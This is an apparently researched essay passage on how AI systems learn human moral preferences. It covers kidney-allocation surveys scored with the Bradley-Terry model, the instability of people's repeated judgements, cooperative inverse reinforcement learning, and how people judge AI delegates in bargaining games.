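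They then gave each of the three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw every pair and had to pick which patient should get the only available kidney.

To turn these choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score and assumes that:

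probability of choosing i over j = score of i / (score of i + score of j)

This is the random utility model in another form, with exp(σ × u) as the score. In a small example from the paper, 100 people compare each pair among patients A, B and C. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 1. Since 63 people prefer A to B, that comparison alone would give B a score of 37/63, or 0.59. Since 72 prefer A to C, C would get 28/72, or 0.39. With these scores, 60 people would be expected to prefer B to C, but only 58 do. The fitting procedure therefore adjusts the scores until each patient's predicted and actual numbers of wins match, which gives B 0.57 and C 0.40.

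| | Actual choices | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 63 | 64 |
| A over C | 72 | 71 |
| B over C | 58 | 59 |
| Total wins for A, B and C | 135, 95, 70 | 135, 95, 70 |

The same procedure, applied to all 8,092 choices in the survey, gave the scores in the third column below.

| Profile | Share of its comparisons won | Score | Score from three multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
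| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The 63.3 percent follows from the other seven shares, since all eight must average 50.)

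The last column comes from a simpler model with one number for each attribute. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. (The published table assigns these scores to different profiles, but the multiplication only works in the order given here.) Three numbers therefore describe the group's judgements about eight profiles quite well.

A score of 0.236 for the second patient means that about 81 percent of people would choose to save the first. It doesn't mean that saving the second is worth about a quarter as much, because those people could all think the difference trivial. Freedman and colleagues make the same point, and they also tested whether the size of the scores matters.

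### Breaking ties between equally large sets

Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible, ignoring the patients' profiles. It then picks, from the sets with that many transplants, the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favor a higher-scoring patient, because the survey hadn't asked anyone to weigh two patients against three.

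Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with only one of the other two. If one type B patient is 30 with cancer in remission, the other is 70 and otherwise healthy, and neither drank much, the algorithm picks the younger one, who scores 0.236 to the older one's 0.070.

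Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. About 62 percent of pairs found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. Patients of every profile had roughly that chance when it didn't use them. The scores redistributed transplants without noticeably changing their number, so that patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

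The effect fell almost entirely on pairs that were already hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match whatever their profile. A 70-year-old heavy drinker's chance of a match therefore fell much more if they had type O than if their blood type was easy to match.

Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made almost no difference. The spacing can matter, though, when two sets of swaps tie on the number of patients saved. Suppose one set saves a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, and another saves two patients with the second profile. The first set has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced ones (1.998 to 1.993). Such ties evidently had little influence in the simulated pool,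 but they could matter more in another.

If only the order of the scores matters, a narrow majority counts as much as a unanimous one. According to the fitted scores, about 66 percent of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old with cancer who drank heavily. The algorithm favours the older patient in every such tie, and the views of the other third have no effect.

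### The same case on another day

The survey asked each person about each pair once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared in every session. The patients and their attributes were reordered each time so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated cases. The larger of the two studies had 52 participants who answered enough questions to be included, and it repeated the six cases twice per session.

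Three of the repeated cases were easy, and people gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on average. The other three were contested, and people gave their usual answer 86 to 88 percent of the time. In one contested case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and would be able to work longer hours than A. People chose A 53 percent of the time.

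That measure makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who chose all 20 answers by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. We estimate from the published averages and standard deviations that two answers by the same person to the same contested case would differ about a fifth of the time.

People varied widely in how consistently they answered. Some split their answers to a contested case evenly, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer to give their less usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the case above). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either, because the patients in one of the easy cases differed on all five attributes. The best predictor was how close the two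 patients were by the person's own estimated weights, as the random utility model predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, and models of two different people about 74 percent. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each model of the same person learned from only one session and was noisier than the models of different people, which learned from all their sessions. The researchers' benchmark for a stable person reached about 88 percent, but it followed a fixed rule without any error, so someone with constant weights and ordinary random errors would also fall short of it.

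A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability. Among 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, answers to repeated cases changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Answers were least stable when the attributes favoured different patients and when people considered many attributes. About 1,000 other participants had dropped out or failed attention checks, so a less conscientious sample might well give less stable answers.

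Models trained on an individual's answers made more mistakes about people whose judgements were unstable. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated weights were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. Some of these extra errors are unavoidable, since no model can correctly predict two opposite answers to the same question. But for the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse over time, which suggests that some people's standards had shifted.

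Nearly half of the participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a system should learn from their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers also need people's reasons.

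This instability complicates choosing questions efficiently, because the close calls that reveal most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other are also the ones she answers least reliably. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises designers to check how much answers are likely to vary before letting an algorithm choose each question based on earlier answers.

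### Rules of thumb and weighted sums

To find out how people reach such judgements, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public as they compared patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Some ignored a two-year difference in time on the waiting list but would have counted a larger one, and two gave weight to a patient's children only if the children or the patient were young.

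Suppose a person scores each patient by the years of life they would gain, plus 8 points if they have any dependents, and a system has learned to add 5 points for each dependent instead.

| Patient A | Patient B | The person picks | The system picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 1 dependent | 12 years, none | A (18 to 12) | A (15 to 12) |
| 10 years, 2 dependents | 22 years, none | B (22 to 18) | B (22 to 20) |
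| 10 years, 3 dependents | 15 years, 1 dependent | B (23 to 18) | A (25 to 20) |

The system looks accurate until both patients have dependents.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn such rules. It transforms each attribute, for example by treating one dependent and two as the same, and then adds up the results. The paper compares the model with ten standard methods on data from Boerstler and colleagues. The model predicted 90 percent of choices in both studies, while logistic regression, a plain weighted sum, predicted 90 and 89 percent, and a random forest predicted 86 and 85 percent.

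The weighted sum was good enough for prediction. The new model's advantage is that people can read its rules. In its rules for one participant, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and years of life gained mattered only if a patient had no dependents. But the model's accuracy for this person was 78 percent, compared with 76 for the weighted sum, and that gap is too small to show that she reasoned this way. The new model did better on simulated people (89 percent against 85), whom Cousins and colleagues had programmed with rules of this kind.

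A system that only breaks ties among patients like those in the survey may not need the more complicated model. That model is more useful for other kinds of patients, or when doctors have to explain to a patient why someone else got the kidney.

### What differs from dividing money

Being generous in a dictator game costs the participant money. In the kidney surveys, respondents gave up nothing and no patient received a kidney, so a careless answer looks the same as a considered one. Bruhin and colleagues could test their weights on trust games with real money, but researchers can hardly let online participants allocate real kidneys, so there is no equivalent test of whether they would choose the same way with a life at stake. Doctors do make such decisions, but Keswani and colleagues note that doctors' judgements may differ from those of laypeople for other reasons.

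Respondents may also answer as policymakers. In the interviews, Keswani and colleagues told people at the start that the study was about whether AI could help with kidney allocation, and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing the rules. Many then mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a policy ought to decide. Knowing about the AI may also have made them stricter about fairness, as it did Treiman and colleagues' trainers, but the interviews had no uninformed group for comparison. For an allocation system, a considered view about policy may in any case be closer to what designers want than a private reaction. (Anyone who expects her answers to be pooled with other people's may also exaggerate them.)

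The attributes shown to respondents limit what a system can learn. If respondents only see patients aged 30 and 70, their choices don't show how they would treat a 50-year-old. Freedman and colleagues left out race so that their algorithm could not learn to use it, but they acknowledge that subtler forms of bias may remain. For example, later studies included obesity, which some interviewees hesitated to count against patients because it can result from poverty or genetics. Several people also asked for information they weren't given and said it might change their answer.

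Even when participants see an attribute, its weight doesn't show why it matters to them. Interviewees who favoured patients with a long wait gave at least three reasons: these patients needed a kidney more urgently, had suffered longer on dialysis, or deserved their turn. If a better measure of urgency became available, the first reason would no longer support counting the wait itself, but the third still would.

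In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) think that this makes "patient A or patient B" the wrong question, because it asks people about the means of allocation instead of its ends. In their work on heart transplants, people compare outcomes for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants and equity. An algorithm uses about 40 questions per person to learn how much each outcome matters to them, then searches for the policy that does best under those weights. Adding people's written explanations and a language model didn't make the predictions more accurate than those of a weighted sum.

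The current American policy for hearts achieves 66 percent of what would have been possible with hindsight, and their policy achieves 95 percent, both measured by the standard they learned. These figures show that the search works but not that the standard is right, since the new policy was built to score well on that standard and the current one wasn't. People may also find it harder to weigh a lower death rate against a more equal one than to compare two patients, but the approach would spare them from guessing which patients to favour to get the results they want.

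Finally, patients, doctors and the public may want different things. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and members of the public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. In another study, kidney specialists wanted to judge patients' health and leave social questions to policymakers. More data from one group would not resolve such a disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose judgements count. Freedman and colleagues say a real kidney exchange would need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

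### Why designers use these judgements anyway

The main argument for using people's judgements is that kidney exchanges already set priorities. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees usually choose the weights, often in an ad hoc way that outsiders can't follow. With a survey, outsiders can at least see where the weights came from, and designers can test their effects before anyone is harmed. Zilberstein and colleagues report that stakeholders' comparisons of patient attributes have already informed the American policy for allocating lungs.

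Learning from judgements also means designers don't have to choose and program in a moral theory. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and most are too vague for a computer to use in deciding which of two patients to match. The public's list of relevant attributes provides some structure, and the system learns the rest from people's comparisons. Some people also hope that such a system would be less affected than people are by tiredness, bias and limited attention.

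Instability in people's answers weakens these arguments less than it might seem to. Boerstler and colleagues accept that a single survey may be enough where the answer is clear, because people rarely change their answers in such cases. They recommend repeated questions for close calls in decisions as serious as allocating a kidney. When a person is indifferent between the options, her answers can change without her standards changing.

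The original algorithm matched just as many pairs without ranking patients, and it gave every profile about the same chance, so some people may think that close calls should go to a lottery. Freedman and colleagues' respondents could not choose a lottery because they had to pick a patient every time. A third option, to give both patients an equal chance, would show how many of the choices behind the scores were preferences that people wanted a system to act on.

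## Whether to learn from what people do or from what they teach

Many of the people interviewed about kidney patients mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a policy should decide. People can mix the two in a similar way whenever they know that a system is learning from their choices. If a woman rejects more unfair offers when she is training a system than she otherwise would, the developer has two records of her choices and must decide which one the system should follow. There are good arguments for following her ordinary choices, for following what she teaches, and for rules that override both.

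### Ordinary choices as the target

The argument for learning from ordinary choices is that a person has to live with the results when a system answers offers for her, and the best evidence of the results she wants comes from choices in which nothing else was at stake. A choice that also trains an AI mixes what she wants for herself with what she hopes the AI will learn. Treiman and colleagues note that AI models often learn from human behaviour on the assumption that the data are unbiased, and conclude from their experiments that this is false. If ordinary choices are the right target, the developer should measure how much people change their choices when they are training an AI, and remove that effect.

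Ordinary choices also depend less on the details of the training. In Frankfurt, the average β ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 depending on how the algorithm's decisions would affect the dictators and strangers. A developer who wanted to use the preference that people teach would have to choose the rules under which they teach it.

Learning from what people do has a weak point, which is that a system's choices are not isolated in the way a person's often are. Someone who accepts $2 from a stranger loses nothing if they never meet again. But if her assistant accepts $2 from everybody, proposers who know this will keep offering $2, whereas an assistant that rejects anything below $4 might get her $4. She could therefore reasonably accept the low offer herself and want the assistant to refuse it.

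### Teaching as better evidence

A trainer who rejects $2 for that reason is telling the developer what the system should do, which her ordinary choices can only suggest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because the robot's later actions affect her reward too, she has a reason to teach it.

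The game differs in two ways from the inverse reinforcement learning used on the cooks. First, the robot learns to serve the person's wants without adopting them as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Second, the game does not assume that she acts as efficiently as she would alone, because efficient behavior can be a poor way to teach. If she makes one cup quickly, the robot may not see where she keeps the spare coffee.

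In one example, a woman makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | It then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
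| Two staples | 1.02 | She prefers staples | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She values both equally | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples would be her best choice if nobody were learning from it. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains about 4.1 from what the robot does next. One of each gives the higher total whenever 51 exceeds both 92 × (1 − θ) and 92 × θ, which is true for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. Her choice slightly misrepresents her preferences, since she does not value both equally, but it gets her the supplies she wants.

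Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that ordinary behaviour is not always the best lesson, even for a robot that expects ordinary behaviour. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. They also simulated a robot watching a person move around a grid with several rewarding areas. A person maximising her own reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a person who was teaching also visited the other good area, and the robot did better afterwards. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game. The simulated person again taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up better off.

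These results describe what the two players can achieve if they agree beforehand on what each action will mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such an agreement. The game also assumes that the robot works for only one person. When many people train one system, each may gain by exaggerating their preferences, so their lessons may not show what they really want.

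People can also be sincere and still teach an AI badly. Treiman and colleagues worry that doctors might train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses, which would make the doctors less open to other evidence. The doctors would be teaching the AI to behave as they like, but sacrificing the accurate diagnoses they presumably also want.

### Mistaking an ordinary choice for a lesson

A system often cannot tell whether someone is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person who simply pursues her goal "literal" and one who tries to convey it "pedagogic". They ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

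Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but thinks there is an even chance that it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is fine, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, the probability that the grass is fine falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person therefore learns too little from her, while one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher can become certain that the grass is forbidden when it is fine.

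Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game where the person and the system share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. a teacher whom the system takes for a teacher;
2. a teacher whom the system takes literally;
3. a literal person whom the system takes literally;
4. a literal person whom the system takes for a teacher.

If a system responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, no other system can do better when that assumption is true. The first combination therefore does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth. The second does at least as well as the third because the proof assumes that a teacher does at least as well as a literal person when the system takes both literally.

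Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group, the teachers, also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route. The literal interpretation recovered the tiles' values more accurately for both groups, although the difference was not significant for the teachers.

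One reason is that not everyone who is told about a learner teaches. The teaching model fit only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the teaching interpretation was still right 90 percent of the time, more often than the literal one. The real teachers must therefore also have departed from the model in other ways.

The teaching model had nevertheless predicted their routes better than the literal model. Milli and Dragan use an invented example to show how a model can predict better but infer worse. Two kinds of people take nine actions between them. One model has the right frequency for every action, and another has the wrong frequencies for one kind of person, yet the second is better at identifying which kind of person acted. This happens only because both models assume that the two kinds are equally common, when one is twice as common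 as the other, and the second model's wrong frequencies partly offset that error. With the correct proportions, the first model would do better. A more realistic model of how people teach therefore may not improve inferences if another assumption is wrong.

### Rules that come from neither record

Klockmann and colleagues want designers to build in explicit moral guidelines. Telling their dictators that the algorithm would also decide for strangers did not measurably make them fairer, so people who know how their choices will be used may still teach the algorithm to be selfish. The researchers think guidelines matter most in societies where people rarely move up or down, because the dictators became less selfish only when they might end up in the other person's position.

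This argument holds even if people are not especially bad. A dictator's choices, whether ordinary or taught, reflect only her view, and the receiver is affected without having a say. A rule can protect him. For example, a system that must leave everybody at least a quarter of the total cannot give its user 800 and the other person 200, whatever the user's β is. It can still use her β to choose among the splits that the rule allows. Outsiders can also read such a rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a random forest.

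The difficulty is choosing the rule. In the earlier example, the first split gave the dictator 350 points and the receiver 680, and the second gave them 310 and 1,060. The first is better under a rule against inequality or a rule that puts the worse-off person first, but the second is better under a rule that favours larger totals. An even split can be unfair when one person did all the work. Klockmann and colleagues say that the guidelines should depend on an assessment of universal and culture-specific moral preferences, which means asking people again. Those people will be teaching, because they will know that their answers will become a rule.

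### What a rejected $3 could mean

Suppose a woman training an AI rejects an offer of $3 out of $10. A developer then uses her rejection to build an assistant that will bargain for her. Where the rejection provides no information, the assistant uses the Zurich averages, an α of 0.08 and a β of 0.26.

| How the system interprets her | What it concludes | If somebody offers her $3 | If she has to make an offer |
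|---|---|---|---|
| She was acting for herself | Her α is below −0.75 | Rejects | Offers as little as the other person is likely to accept |
| She was teaching an AI to make offers | $3 is too little to offer anyone | Accepts | Offers more than $3 |
| She was teaching an AI to answer offers | An AI should refuse $3 | Rejects | Offers more than $3, if she holds herself to the same standard |
| She was following a habit | Very little | Accepts | Offers as little as the other person is likely to accept |

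The first row uses the earlier threshold for a $3 offer, which is worth 3 + 4α to her. A low α doesn't predict her own offers, because a proposer who keeps most of the money is ahead, and her weight when ahead is β. With a β of 0.26, each extra dollar she keeps is worth more to her than the dollar the other person loses, so the assistant could refuse $3 on her behalf and also offer somebody else $3.

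If she was teaching an AI to make offers, the assistant has learned how to treat others but not how to respond to their offers, so it uses the average α, values the $3 offer at 3.32, and accepts. If she was teaching an AI to respond to offers, the same rejection leads the assistant to reject the $3. The developer therefore needs to know which job she thought she was training the AI to do.

Suppose she was teaching an AI to make offers and her real α is −0.05. Accepting $3 is then worth 2.80 to her, and an assistant that takes her rejection literally loses her that amount each time. Now suppose she was acting for herself, with an α of −0.8, and the assistant wrongly assumes she was teaching. It accepts an offer worth −0.20 to her, when rejecting it would have been worth 0. The literal interpretation leads to the larger loss here, although it was the safer one in Milli and Dragan's ranking.

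The ranking fails because it wrongly assumes that a teacher does at least as well as a literal person when the system takes her literally. This woman would have done better by accepting the $3. She could have foreseen that only if she knew how the assistant would use her rejection, and Treiman and colleagues had not told their trainers how the AI would learn. A developer who wants people to teach should first explain what the system will infer from each choice and where it will apply the inference.

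One rejection is not enough to distinguish these interpretations, because all of them predict it, but her choices before and after the training might be. Someone acting for herself would reject $3 both before and after, a teacher would accept it both times, and someone who formed a habit during the training would accept it before but not after. The assistant could also ask her, though it would not need to ask about every offer. It can accept $5 on any interpretation, because that offer gives neither person less than the other and violates no plausible standard she might have been teaching.

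### The standard people apply to a delegate

The people who receive the assistant's offers and rejections may judge it differently than its user does. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou report two experiments on this, with samples chosen to represent the British and American populations.

The first is the dictator-game experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated divisions of £10 made by a person or by a language model acting on a person's behalf. In the second, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Either both players were human, or a language model replaced the proposer or the responder.

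Participants rated actions on a four-level scale from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (1). They earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly drawn action matched the most common rating in their group. This standard way of measuring a social norm gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate, even if their own opinions differed.

The table shows how much the ratings changed when a language model replaced a person. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

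| Amount for the other player or responder | A model gives it | A model rejects it | A person rejects it from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −0.18* | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.20* | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15* |

(For a gift of nothing, one published table has −0.01, but its confidence interval and a second table both imply −0.10.)

People therefore held a delegate to a stricter standard than a person when it divided money, and to about the same standard when it refused an unfair division. The researchers had expected people to find rejections less appropriate when they came from a model. The woman's assistant should therefore cause no more offence by refusing $3 than she would herself, but it would probably cause more than she would by giving somebody only $3. The participants were rating strangers, though, so the study cannot show whether they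 would hold their own delegate to the standard they apply to themselves.

The finding about rejections is also less secure than the one about gifts. Niszczota and Antoniou chose the size of the second experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Before correction for multiple tests, rejecting an offer of $0 or $2 looked slightly less appropriate for a model.

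Niszczota and Antoniou think that people want a delegate to be neither mean to others nor too generous with its user's money. The last column supports the claim about excess generosity, because people found it more acceptable to turn down a model's offers of $6 or more. The claim about meanness is harder to support, because an even split also lost 0.20 and giving away £6 lost 0.12, and a demand for more generosity cannot explain these losses. Some participants may have objected to leaving the decision to a machine at all, in which case changing the split would not satisfy them.

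How people treat a delegate matters as much as how they rate it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) finds that in all five of its games of trust, cooperation, coordination and bargaining, people made decisions that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI rather than a human. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, responders in that study also demanded more from a language model than from a person, even though American raters did not consider it more acceptable to refuse a language model's low offers. An assistant that makes exactly the offers its user would make could therefore have more of them refused, in which case copying her usual behaviour would not reliably get her usual results.

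### Observing people before they know

The most direct way to record ordinary choices is to tell people about training only afterwards, but this conflicts with consent. Klockmann and colleagues told their participants about the algorithm and say that the European Union's proposed AI law also required this. However, the passage they quote from the 2021 draft only requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not mention training. A company could follow that passage and still not tell users what an AI system learns from their choices, but users might feel deceived when they found out, and privacy rules increasingly require more.

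A developer could instead record the choices for another purpose, such as completing the user's purchases, and ask her permission before any system learns from them. The user keeps control over her data, and she makes her choices before she knows they might be used for learning. But this works only once per person and leaves out people who refuse.

Telling people that only a few of their choices will train the system, without saying which, would also influence what they choose. Dictator-game players in Frankfurt chose more selfishly when they supplied only part of the training data. Even a perfect record of a person's ordinary choices would not show whether she wants the system to repeat them.

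### Paying people to choose sincerely

Another remedy is to make people bear the consequences of insincere choices. In Frankfurt, the algorithm's decision affected earnings, so a dictator who misrepresented her preferences risked a decision she did not want. This works well when a system serves one person and its decisions resemble the choices it learned from.

Paying people according to their choices reveals their preferences less well when other considerations affect the payment. The coin toss over payoffs could make a selfish player in a dictator game look generous, and people who share a system can still gain by exaggerating their preferences. In kidney allocation, no acceptable payment would reproduce the real stakes.

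Researchers can also pay people only for answers that somebody can check. Niszczota and Antoniou could pay people for guessing the most common rating because they could count the ratings. Nobody can look up a woman's true α, so nobody can pay her for revealing it. She may also sincerely reject $3 because she wants a fairer AI. If the developer paid a larger bonus for her choices, he still would not know which of her reasons had moved her, and she might just find it too expensive to teach the AI fairness by rejecting the offer.

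### Asking people to approve the result

The developer could also show her what the system has inferred and ask whether it should act on that. For the rejected $3, the developer might ask, "Should your assistant turn down offers like this, avoid making them to others, or both?" Her answer could quickly resolve an ambiguity that would remain after many more rejections. She could also approve a rule she does not follow herself.

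There is little evidence on how well such approval works. The Frankfurt dictators' high ratings of the 31st decision did not differ significantly between the five groups, although the groups had trained their algorithms quite differently. That may be because option X was the likely decision in every group, so most dictators were rating the same outcome. Their satisfaction with the decision also correlated strongly (0.72) with how well they thought it matched their preferences, so some may have called it accurate because they liked what it paid them.

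A better test would use two systems, one that learned from a person's ordinary choices and one that learned from her teaching. The researchers would find cases where the two disagree, show her both decisions without saying which system made which, and carry out the one she picks. If most people picked the decisions based on their teaching, developers would have good reason to stop treating the training effect as an error.

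Her pick would also be a choice made to direct a system, so the test might be biased towards teaching. It would also leave out the person who receives $3 from the assistant. Judging by the British ratings, he would find that split less appropriate from the assistant than from her, even if she approved of it.
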